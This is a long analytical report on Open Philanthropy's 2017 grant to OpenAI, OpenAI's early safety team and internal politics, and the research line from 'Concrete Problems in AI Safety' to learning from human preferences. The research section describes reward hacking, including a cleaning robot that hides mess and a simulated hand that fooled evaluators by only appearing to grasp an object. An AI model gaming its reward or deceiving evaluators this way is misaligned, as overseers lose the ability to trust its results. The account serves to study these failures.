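Moskovitz put the probability that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". That is plainly right, but critics could still argue that OpenAI would have had less money or worse terms. He also addressed that argument, saying that OpenAI would most likely have raised its next money and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its first donors might have given more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI progress and was sceptical that it had sped it up.

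One critic compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a result that would impress investors. The $30 million grant would buy 30 draws, which give a 26% chance of at least one such result. But OpenAI raised roughly $137 million in cash as a charity, including the grant, so the grant would increase its chance from 66% with 107 draws to 75% with 137. Although the 1% is invented, at any fixed chance per draw, $30 million adds less when a laboratory has more money from elsewhere.

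Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy because OpenAI needed to replace $30 million, at whatever valuation it could get, and did not need a result good enough to raise $1 billion. As a director of Vicarious, he had seen a pure research laboratory raise many rounds, each time by getting an investor excited about the story and reaching some smaller technical milestones.

He also mentioned that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the rest of the promised billion. In practice, Musk, the largest donor, was cutting back. The investor Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2026) that Musk had been holding the team "hostage" and that Altman "had to look for other sources of money". Khosla invested in OpenAI's for-profit company and is hardly neutral, but the timing supports his account, since Musk stopped his regular quarterly payments in 2017.

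OpenAI's tax filings suggest that the money mattered. From 2016 to 2018, the nonprofit received $5.5 million more in contributions than it spent. Without the first two instalments of the grant, it would have spent $14.5 million more than it received. These figures leave out any savings from 2015 and any income other than contributions. OpenAI would therefore have had to find money elsewhere or spend less, probably by some time in 2018. At that year's rate of spending, the full $30 million grant would have lasted about seven months.

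### What OpenAI could have done without the money

| Option | Likely effect on speed | Likely effect on control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring in investors earlier | Similar, or faster if they paid in much more than $30 million | Investors gain influence sooner, and Karnofsky has no vote on the terms |
| Ask existing donors for more | Little change | OpenAI depends more on a few rich people, including Musk |
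| Find another philanthropist | Little change | Depends on the donor, who may care less about safety |
| Take only the safety grant it first sought | Somewhat slower | Open Philanthropy can set conditions but may have no seat |
| Hire fewer people or buy fewer processors | Slower | No change |
| Join a richer company | Probably faster | The nonprofit's board loses control |

The grant clearly sped up OpenAI's research only if OpenAI would have spent less without it. For a few months, it quite plausibly would have. Sutskever wanted many more processors in July 2017, and with less money OpenAI might have bought them later or bought fewer.

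It is harder to imagine OpenAI staying small for long. Its founders were already discussing a for-profit company in the summer of 2017, after Open Philanthropy had promised its money, so they evidently thought $10 million a year was far too little for their plans. If the grant let them delay raising money from investors, it may have slowed them down. Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019 was about 19 times what the nonprofit had spent in 2018, and getting that much several months earlier could easily have outweighed the loss of the $30 million grant.

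But earlier investors would have seen a less impressive lab and might have offered much less. The founders' talks about a for-profit also broke down in September 2017, so an early deal would not have been easy to get. The grant probably sped up or slowed down OpenAI by months at most, and it isn't clear which. Moskovitz sounds too sure that the money added nothing, but his critics need to explain why nobody else would have paid.

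Open Philanthropy's endorsement could have sped up AI progress more than its money did. If it persuaded capable people who worried about AI to join OpenAI, some of them will have helped make its systems more powerful. Nobody has counted these people, and many would have joined anyway, since Amodei and Christiano were there before the grant.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky conceded more than Moskovitz did. He told Patel that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, other things being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

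That comparison might justify founding OpenAI, but it doesn't help justify the grant. If OpenAI would have existed either way, as Moskovitz believes, then withholding the grant would not have led to a substitute company. Karnofsky seems to have seen the difference, because he went on to call the grant "a completely different thing" and defended it as a chance to take part in early decisions.

He also explained that Open Philanthropy tried to understand the possible downsides of a big decision until further research was no longer worthwhile, then went ahead if it still expected more good than harm, rather than trying to avoid harm in every case. Its public reasons for the OpenAI grant did not address whether the money might speed up AI. Its staff may have considered that danger privately, but readers in 2017 had no way to check.

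Karnofsky returned to the broader issue in July 2025, after joining Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he considered what would happen if everyone who thought AI extremely dangerous and wanted the world to go much slower stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent, and he thought the result would be worse overall. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife. Even if he is right about 2025, the argument is weaker for 2017, when far fewer companies were trying to build very general AI and one laboratory's growth could matter more.

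### Benefits that nobody can describe

If the money had little effect on the speed of AI progress, the case for the grant depends on what Karnofsky achieved as a director. His supporters say he achieved something but that they can't give details. The most direct public claim is second-hand. A participant in an online discussion remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that Karnofsky's board seat had led to positive changes, but that a confidentiality agreement stopped her from describing them.

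An outsider can hardly judge this without knowing which decision changed, what OpenAI would otherwise have done, and whether the change lasted. The people who know are mostly on the funder's side, and they can say that things went well without breaking a confidence. Someone who thought the board seat had achieved nothing would have less reason to speak up. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that he had not signed a nondisparagement agreement with OpenAI, so he was apparently free to criticise it, but directors normally have to keep board discussions private.

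In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. Some critics took this as proof that the board seat had failed, and in 2024 one critic wanted everyone responsible for the grant kept away from decisions about AI safety. But Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, so the failed dismissal is poor evidence about his time there.

Constantin had foreseen the difficulty in April 2017, in the same discussion of Hoffman's essay. She argued that a funder that backs the most effective groups can publish its comparisons for others to check. If it instead chooses groups because it expects to influence them, she wrote, it will find it much harder to account for the results, because "all of your positive influence is happening behind closed doors".

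## Where the safety team sat inside the nonprofit

Any influence Karnofsky had on OpenAI's safety research went through very few people. In July 2017, four months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant, Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano (Wiblin, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, 2017). Both had joined in 2016.

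### Who joined, and when

In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the lab he had in mind. OpenAI launched that December, apparently without a separate safety group. Brockman had tried and failed to recruit Amodei for the founding team, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima. Amodei had helped lead a well-known speech recognition project, so Brockman may have wanted him more for his skill in machine learning than for his views on risk.

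Christiano arrived first. Brockman, in *Team update*, welcomed him as a Berkeley PhD student who had written extensively about AI safety. The post has no date, but it mentions work on a toolkit that OpenAI released in April 2016, and it appeared before the next staff announcement in August. Christiano was probably an intern then, because OpenAI's January 2017 *Team update* listed him among former interns who had joined full-time. This would also explain why the OpenAI Foundation, when it appointed him to its board in 2026, dated his leadership of OpenAI's alignment research from 2017.

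Amodei remembered joining in July 2016, and OpenAI announced his arrival in August. In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced Jack Clark, a journalist from Bloomberg, as Strategy and Communications Director, whose duties included policy. So OpenAI had two safety researchers and someone to work on policy about seven months before the grant became public.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were in talks at some point in 2016, so the dates alone can't rule out that the prospect of a grant affected hiring. Christiano's move to a full-time job, some time between August and January, is the hiring decision most likely to have overlapped with the talks. But he was already working at OpenAI, and Brockman had been trying to recruit Amodei since 2015. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI hired either of them to please a funder.

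Geoffrey Irving was probably the first researcher to join the team after the grant. Amodei told Wiblin in July 2017 that a third person would start within a few weeks, and the Timelines Wiki lists a New York Times story of 13 August about Amodei, Christiano and Irving's safety work at OpenAI. Irving had worked on using neural networks to prove theorems, and Amodei, who was involved in hiring for safety, described him as a friend. Joshua Achiam, who now works on the safe deployment of advanced AI, testified at the Musk trial that he joined OpenAI as an intern that September and became a full-time employee in December, according to Piedmont Exedra.

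### A few people out of fifty

The table combines OpenAI's own announcements with Amodei's interview and with trial testimony reported in The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026).

| Date | People at OpenAI | Safety team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | 45 | Amodei and Christiano |
| July 2017 | about 55 | Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due |
| February 2018 | roughly 50 to 60 at a staff meeting | unknown |
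| March 2019 | around 100 | unknown |

Brockman later said that OpenAI had about 40 staff at the beginning of 2017. It did not grow steadily. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted it to have 80 people by January 2018, but it probably fell well short, judging by the attendance in February. Hagey and Jin report that OpenAI dismissed 10% to 20% of its staff of 60 during 2017, after Musk asked for a list of every employee's contributions.

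Two people out of 55 is less than 4%. When Wiblin asked how much of OpenAI's work concerned safety, Amodei gave a slightly higher number, saying three or four people were actively doing technical work on it. The team had no clear boundary. Tom Brown, who joined OpenAI by January 2017, co-wrote the team's paper on learning from human preferences, but Amodei did not count him as a member. John Schulman, one of the founding researchers, had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

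The grant could have paid for many more safety researchers, but the safety team had not grown in the four months since the announcement. That is too short a time to prove much. Amodei's explanation of what was holding the team back is more informative. He said that many people in the AI community cared deeply about safety, but that he lacked very strong machine-learning researchers. OpenAI would not lower its technical standard for someone who wanted to work on safety. If he was right, a donation could pay the salaries of suitable people once he found them, but it couldn't quickly make the team much larger.

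OpenAI has not published the safety team's budget, its share of the processors, or the number of its members in 2018 or 2019. Sutskever's reports to Musk roughly show what else competed for the founders' attention. In June 2017 he began sending updates every two weeks. The first, in the emails OpenAI (2024) released, covered computing power, the video game Dota 2, software that learns new games, a robotic hand, and training AI systems by having them compete with each other. He did not name the preferences paper, which came out that month, though he may have counted it among "a few more cool smaller projects".

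In July Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of the work people can do. He wanted the best results in the field each year, many more processors, more staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. He did not list safety research. Further down, he reported progress on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, altered slightly to make an AI system misread them. Amodei considered these a safety problem. Sutskever promised to solve it completely by the end of August, but researchers were still working on it years later.

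Sutskever's silence about the safety team suggests that in the summer of 2017 the founders did not see expanding it as one of the laboratory's most pressing needs, even though a board member had promised to argue for a larger team. It doesn't prove that he thought the team's work unimportant, because he was writing to OpenAI's biggest donor about what he wanted to buy, and two or three safety researchers needed little hardware.

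### Managers, directors and housemates

The team had only two or three members and hardly needed a formal leader. Amodei handled its hiring and spoke for it in 2017. The OpenAI Foundation credits Christiano with leading alignment research from that year until 2021. Both descriptions can be right, since Amodei also worked on other projects and became a research director.

OpenAI has published no chart of who reported to whom in those years. The safety researchers probably came under Brockman and Sutskever, who ran the laboratory from day to day. Hagey and Jin's account gives some indirect support for this. They report that after Musk left in early 2018, Amodei and Altman agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that those two would not be in charge. He later learned that Altman had told Brockman and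 Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei thought this conflicted with the promise.

In November 2019 Altman emailed the board that Amodei, who had asked to become vice president of research, would report directly to him. A year later Amodei would stay only if he could report directly to the board, so he presumably did not already do so. Hagey and Jin relied largely on interviews with unnamed people at two companies that are now bitter rivals, so their account of private promises calls for some caution. They quote from the 2019 email, however, so that part is more reliable.

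The safety team also had no right to stop an experiment or a release, as far as public documents from before 2019 show. In 2015 Altman planned a bylaw on dangerous releases, which researchers' employment contracts were to mention. It would have left the decision to the directors, so a safety researcher who thought a release dangerous would still have had to convince them. Members of the team could argue with their managers, try to win over colleagues, or resign.

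They did have an unusual informal route to the board, because Amodei and Christiano shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky could already talk to OpenAI's leaders before he had a vote on the board. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman was a friend of Daniela Amodei's, often visited the house, and became interested in effective altruism through Karnofsky. In early 2016 the three men argued there about how much to tell the public about AI. So OpenAI's management, its future safety team and Open Philanthropy were already talking before the grant, which gave Karnofsky a seat on the board.

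Using such a route could be risky for an employee. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei at a meeting in early 2020 of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. Both denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. Christiano now has a kind of formal position that nobody on the team had in 2017. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

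### How Amodei described the job

Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI progress and that his work might speed it up, though probably not by much. He compared safety research to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. He thought an AI system could in principle destroy humanity, but he disagreed with people at MIRI who considered this the likely outcome. He said there was perhaps a better than even chance that researchers would see how to make AGI safe as they got closer to building it.

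He also described why OpenAI put safety researchers in a laboratory that was trying to build AGI. On this view, people have to be at the forefront of AI to work on its safety, and a laboratory at the forefront is better placed to build safety measures into the final system. The argument explains why Amodei wanted colleagues doing advanced research. But it also gives the laboratory a safety reason to keep up with competitors, and a team that accepts it will find it harder to object when managers want to go faster.

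According to Amodei, most people at OpenAI thought the dangers were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on them yet. He and Christiano were trying to change that view by publishing concrete research. Some colleagues read the preferences paper and understood for the first time what safety work might look like. Others thought it was ordinary machine learning and could not see the connection with AGI. Amodei admitted that they might be right, and said that in that case he would be content to have done some machine-learning research.

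Open Philanthropy hoped its support would make safety work more respectable, and OpenAI's own staff would have been an obvious group to influence. Amodei did not describe such an effect. He named Moskovitz, through Good Ventures, as one of OpenAI's three main donors, along with Musk and Altman, but when he discussed persuading his colleagues, he talked about papers. He may have had no reason to mention the grant there, and an employee might not want to say publicly that a donor had raised his standing at work.

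The team depended on what the rest of OpenAI chose to build. Amodei was excited about Universe, a platform on which AI agents could play thousands of browser games by looking at the screen. He planned to train an agent on one racing game, move it to another, and study how it misbehaved. But OpenAI had trouble making its learning methods work on the platform, because the many copies of an agent did not run in step. Because of this problem, by July 2017 OpenAI was giving Universe less attention and working on a replacement, and Amodei had lost a good place to do safety research.

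He also told Wiblin that his team did "a little bit of strategy stuff", meaning work on how AI laboratories could cooperate with each other and with policymakers. That autumn, Hagey and Jin report, Amodei hired an adviser on ethics and policy. In a presentation to OpenAI's leaders, the adviser suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and eventually help them work with the US government towards some international control of advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and proposed selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, including Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

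OpenAI soon gave up the idea, though Hagey and Jin don't explain why. Amodei could evidently hire someone for a project he cared about and get the leaders to listen, but he could not control what they concluded from it.

### The coin offering

OpenAI was looking for money again in January 2018, after the founders' talks with Musk about a for-profit company had failed. One plan was an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens that many start-ups were using to raise funds at the time. Musk's adviser Zilis later called OpenAI's version a kind of "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers might have received a claim on future computing power.

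On 21 January Altman warned Musk that he had spoken to some of the safety team and that they had many concerns about the offering, including its possible unintended effects. He intended to ask the whole staff for their views the next day. He wrote that the plan had to stay confidential, but that he thought it "really important we get buy-in" and let people comment early. Musk answered "Absolutely" within the hour.

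Altman did not explain what the safety researchers were worried about. But he had sought or heard their views before he consulted everyone else, and he considered their reaction worth reporting to OpenAI's co-chair. This is the most direct documentary evidence from this period that the team's opinion mattered in a decision outside its own research.

Ten days later Musk refused to support the offering, saying it would cause a massive loss of credibility for OpenAI and everyone associated with it. Brockman replied the same evening that he respected the decision, "which matches the evolution of our own thinking", and that Altman was already working on a way to raise money without a public offering. In March Zilis told Musk that OpenAI had given up the coin offering, and in April she told him that Altman had confirmed this again.

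If Brockman was accurate, the founders had begun to change their minds before Musk refused, and the safety team's objections could have been one reason. But Brockman was writing to a donor he badly wanted to keep, and he might naturally have claimed to agree with Musk about a plan Musk had just rejected. The rest of the staff may also have objected on 22 January. Musk's opposition would probably have ended the plan whatever the safety researchers thought, so the episode can't show how much power they had.

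A better test would be a case in which Musk wanted something and the safety researchers did not. The closest is the 2017 layoffs, which Amodei found horrifying and needlessly cruel, according to Hagey and Jin, but OpenAI went ahead with them. But that dispute was about how to treat staff, and managers might have listened more carefully to a warning about safety. It is also unclear whether any of the researchers took their concerns to Karnofsky, because he does not appear in the emails about the coin offering.

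### Brockman on safety and the moral high ground

In his 31 January message refusing the coin offering, Musk also told the other founders that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure compared with Google. Brockman replied by proposing a major expansion. He said that over the next three years OpenAI would have to build its own AI hardware, a very large data centre, and the best software team, which would combine new algorithms, public demonstrations and safety. He wanted 100 people by the end of 2018, 300 a year later and 900 by the end of 2020.

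Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed ways to keep it. OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, give governments trustworthy advice, and be known among researchers for providing public goods. It should also put increasing effort into safety and control, and not use them as a "fig leaf", as Musk had apparently accused other institutions of doing. Brockman thought OpenAI should tell people that it would rather lose a race to AGI than risk destroying the world to win one.

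Brockman evidently thought that working on safety would help OpenAI's reputation, and he was trying to persuade Musk, who had long worried about AI, to stay involved. But he also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", which is a reason to care about safety whatever the effect on reputation. In September 2017 he and Sutskever had criticised AI experts who dismissed the issue because they didn't believe they would build AGI. His concern was probably sincere as well as useful, and it shouldn't be credited to the grant, because he had been talking about AI with Amodei and Karnofsky since early 2016.

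Brockman's email gave Musk a target for the whole staff but none for safety researchers, so it is hard to tell how much he was prepared to spend on them. If they had stayed at about 5% of the staff, which was Wiblin's guess in 2017, the planned 900 people would have included 45 safety researchers. Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers, so a count of the safety team's publications may leave out work that was never made public.

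Brockman also believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. If he and the other managers expected this, they could have thought a fairly small team was enough and seen less need to slow other research while that team finished its work. That period ended in early 2021, just after Amodei and nearly a dozen colleagues had left to found Anthropic. Christiano still called alignment "a difficult technical problem" when he joined the Foundation's board in 2026.

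Three weeks after the email, Musk said goodbye to the staff at the meeting where Achiam challenged him about racing towards AGI. Musk later denied calling anyone a jackass and testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass", according to Lopatto's coverage of the trial for The Verge (2026). In either version, an employee who had been full-time for about two months felt able to question OpenAI's co-chair about safety in front of 50 or 60 people, and Amodei rewarded him with a trophy. The safety researchers had little formal power but some moral authority among the staff.

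### Capabilities, safety and policy

When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it said its roughly 100 employees worked in three main areas: capabilities (advancing what AI systems can do), safety (making sure those systems are aligned with human values), and policy (ensuring appropriate governance for them). The nonprofit kept some educational programmes and policy initiatives.

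Safety had become more prominent since 2017, when the team had two people who also did some strategy work. Policy, one of Clark's several duties in 2016, was now its own area. But OpenAI did not publish how many people worked in each area, and listing three areas does not show that they were similar in size. OpenAI also did not describe what would happen if the safety researchers objected to something the capabilities researchers wanted to do.

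The division was less clear in practice. Amodei and his team had just launched GPT-2, a system that writes text, and his sister Daniela led the language project with Alec Radford, whose research had started it. Amodei had much more influence over OpenAI's research than in 2017, but he had gained it partly by running work that made AI more capable.

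## Research case: from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to learning from human preferences

Amodei and Christiano hoped to win over sceptical colleagues by publishing concrete research, and by the summer of 2017 they had published two papers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out a research agenda nine months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" came out about three months after the announcement and described how to train an AI system on people's judgements. Developers later used versions of that method to train chatbots. The second paper is the obvious place to look for any effect the grant had on OpenAI's technical safety work in its first months.

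### The 2016 agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. It describes five research problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

If the robot earns reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase that is in its quickest path across the room, which is a negative side effect. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things in the office. A more general fix would be to penalise the robot for any difference between the office now and when it started. But the robot would then resist changes made by people too, so it might try to stop staff from moving a chair.

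Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. If a designer notices that a hard-working cleaner uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot might pour it down the drain.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check directly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that somebody has dropped. The robot could ask the office staff whether they had lost anything, but it can't ask about every object, so it has to learn the right behaviour from a small number of answers.

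Safe exploration concerns the experiments a system makes while it learns. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. The last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. Harsh chemicals that worked well on a factory floor could ruin an office. The robot may also fail to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. If it has never seen a pet, it may try to wash one with soap.

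None of these problems requires a superintelligent machine. Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out the extreme scenarios because they thought arguing about them led to needless speculation. Olah (2016) similarly complained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". A year later Amodei told Wiblin that the same kind of problem could arise in an AGI as in a simple program that plays a video game. Researchers could therefore study the problem in the game, where they would quickly learn whether their ideas worked.

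John Schulman was the only one of the six authors who listed OpenAI as his employer. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Christiano was at Berkeley, although he had done a small part of his work at OpenAI. Amodei moved to OpenAI the following month, and it introduced him to its readers as a main co-author of the paper. His research interests were therefore already public when OpenAI hired him.

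Open Philanthropy had closer ties to the paper than OpenAI did. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of his organisation. He didn't name them, but they were presumably Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, whom Open Philanthropy named as advisors elsewhere. He was "very excited" about the paper and recommended it to people who wondered whether anything could be done about the risks and to people who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would most like to fund. Amodei and colleagues thanked Karnofsky, Brockman and Geoffrey Irving for helpful discussions.

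In June 2016, Open Philanthropy publicly described the technical research it wanted by pointing to a list that its own advisors had written. Two of those advisors then worked on part of the list at OpenAI. They would presumably have done much the same work whether or not OpenAI's new donor approved, which makes it very hard to tell afterward whether the donor steered the research.

They took up scalable oversight first. Amodei and colleagues had suggested studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of their attempts. The first solution they listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions the rest of the time. They proposed trying this on Atari games, with an agent that could ask a few questions, such as how many points it had scored when a certain enemy ship blew up. They based much of this discussion on an informal essay from Christiano's blog.

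### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. In an Atari game the reward can be the score, but most useful tasks don't have a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is not clear how to write a formula that measures how well an egg is scrambled from a robot's sensor readings. A person could demonstrate some tasks for the robot to copy, but not if the robot's body is very unlike a human one. People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't define or demonstrate it.

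In principle a person could watch everything the agent does and reward it by hand. But agents of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which makes that far too expensive. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour people prefer, and let the agent practise against its predictions. Three processes run at the same time:

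1. The agent plays its game or moves its simulated robot, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program takes pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that they can't tell.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

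As the agent improves, it gets into situations that the reward model wasn't trained on. The new clips come from those situations, so the person's answers keep correcting the model as the agent's behavior changes.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips because people found it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Comparisons also worked much better than scores as training data in the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games.

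The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. Call the sum of these numbers R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so P is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 0.73. P depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives an estimate of who will win.

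To fit the model, the program needs a measure of how badly each prediction turned out. Christiano and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

loss = −(μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P))

If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose the second, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5. The program discards the comparison if the person couldn't tell. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses the first clip, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they choose the second. The program adds up the losses for all the comparisons and adjusts the network to reduce the total. Either choice changes the gap between the two sums, but the less likely one has almost three times the effect (0.73 against 0.27).

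This formula doesn't account for people sometimes pressing the wrong button. If the two sums differ by 10, the model gives the worse clip only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, and one mistaken answer adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. The model then never gives either choice a probability below 5%, so a single answer can't add more than about 3 to the loss.

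Christiano and colleagues also tried to avoid wasting people's time on easy questions. They usually trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. The program considered ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show, then showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. For example, if all three models give the first clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, the program is unlikely to show that pair. If they give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is the same, but at least two of them must be wrong, and a person's answer will help to show which. In some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. They called it a crude approximation and left a better method for later.

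### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues mostly tested the method on tasks that had a score. They hid the score from the agent, even blacking out the part of the Atari screen that displays it, and used it afterwards to see how well the agent had learned. Contractors gave most of the feedback. They received a short description of the task and typically needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. As a benchmark, the researchers also ran tests with synthetic feedback from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score.

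| Task | Human comparisons | Who judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Mostly contractors | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Mixed, from failure on Qbert to better than normal training on Enduro |
| Backflip | 900 | Researchers | Robot flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Researchers | Robot learns the behaviour |
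| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Researchers | Works much of the time, but changes of scenery confuse the agent |

The robot tasks went best. A person's answer was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful, depending on the task, except with a robot called Ant. There, people's answers were more useful, apparently because they had been instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to help it learn. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to assign reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier.

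The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents matched or came close to the results of training on the real score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert they eventually got near that level, but more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. Human feedback usually did about as well as the same amount of synthetic feedback, or slightly worse. With human feedback, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds from that game are hard to make sense of. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one that the same algorithm had trained on the real score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it seldom learns that overtaking earns points, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

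DeepMind's Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter about the failures, writing in *Learning through human feedback* that in a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all". In the paper, the Breakout agent reaches a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons, but with synthetic feedback. Both accounts could be right if human feedback did much worse on Breakout.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Each test with human feedback was run only once, while the other results were averages of three or five runs, and reinforcement learning results can vary a good deal between runs. For two of the eight robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. Researchers also judged the backflip and the other new behaviours, so those results don't show that untrained people could have taught these behaviours.

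The backflip was still the most persuasive demonstration, because nobody had a score for it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the evaluator spent less than an hour comparing clips, while the simulated robot got about 70 hours of practice. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing by hand a reward formula for a backflip. It worked, but they thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant than the one learned from human feedback.

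The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours of human work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. In 5,500 comparisons, a person sees 11,000 clips of 25 steps each, or 275,000 steps in total. That is about half of one per cent of the 50 million steps for which each agent trained.

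In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, before the agent had learned much. In Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they hit the ball back and forth for as long as they could. Leike and colleagues explained that when feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate the value of situations nobody has judged, and its estimates may be too high. The remedy is to keep asking people for comparisons for as long as the agent is learning.

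That remedy wouldn't have helped with the other failure. OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand moved between the camera and the object and only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the evaluators, who would have kept rewarding the trick if they had kept comparing clips. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, but someone had to notice the trick first. The hand's behavior was much like that of the cleaning robot that covers up a mess.

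With this method, people don't have to write down a goal correctly, but they still have to judge the results correctly. Christiano knew about this limit and saw learning from comparisons as a first step towards techniques such as amplification, which he hoped would let people supervise work they could not judge unaided.

### What the grant can explain

Christiano recalls that he first wrote about this approach in 2015 and took up the project when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, a move OpenAI announced that January. The work therefore probably began a little before Open Philanthropy announced the grant, but after the two organisations had started discussing it. A draft from before June 2017 might have settled the timing, but neither OpenAI nor DeepMind appears to have published one.

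The ideas are easier to trace, since Amodei and colleagues had described most of the plan in June 2016, including the Atari games. In one sentence of his essay *Reward engineering*, Christiano proposed the central idea of training a learner to predict human judgements and then using the predictions "in place of real feedback". He had also argued in his essays for asking people for comparisons rather than scores, and for asking them about the most informative cases. Karnofsky knew Christiano's blog by 2016.

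Christiano and colleagues said that they were following the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had trained agents on people's preferences in 2012. The earlier work used much simpler tasks, and whole attempts instead of short clips. The new contribution in 2017 was making the approach work with large neural networks and complicated behaviour.

The human preferences paper had six authors, three of whom worked at DeepMind, where the grant funded no one. Jan Leike had already co-written a 2016 workshop paper on the closely related problem of agents that incur a penalty to see their rewards. Shane Legg had given detailed comments on "Concrete Problems". DeepMind had its own safety team and presented the human preferences paper as the first result of a continuing collaboration with OpenAI. Karnofsky may have encouraged the collaboration from OpenAI's side, but there is no record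 that he did.

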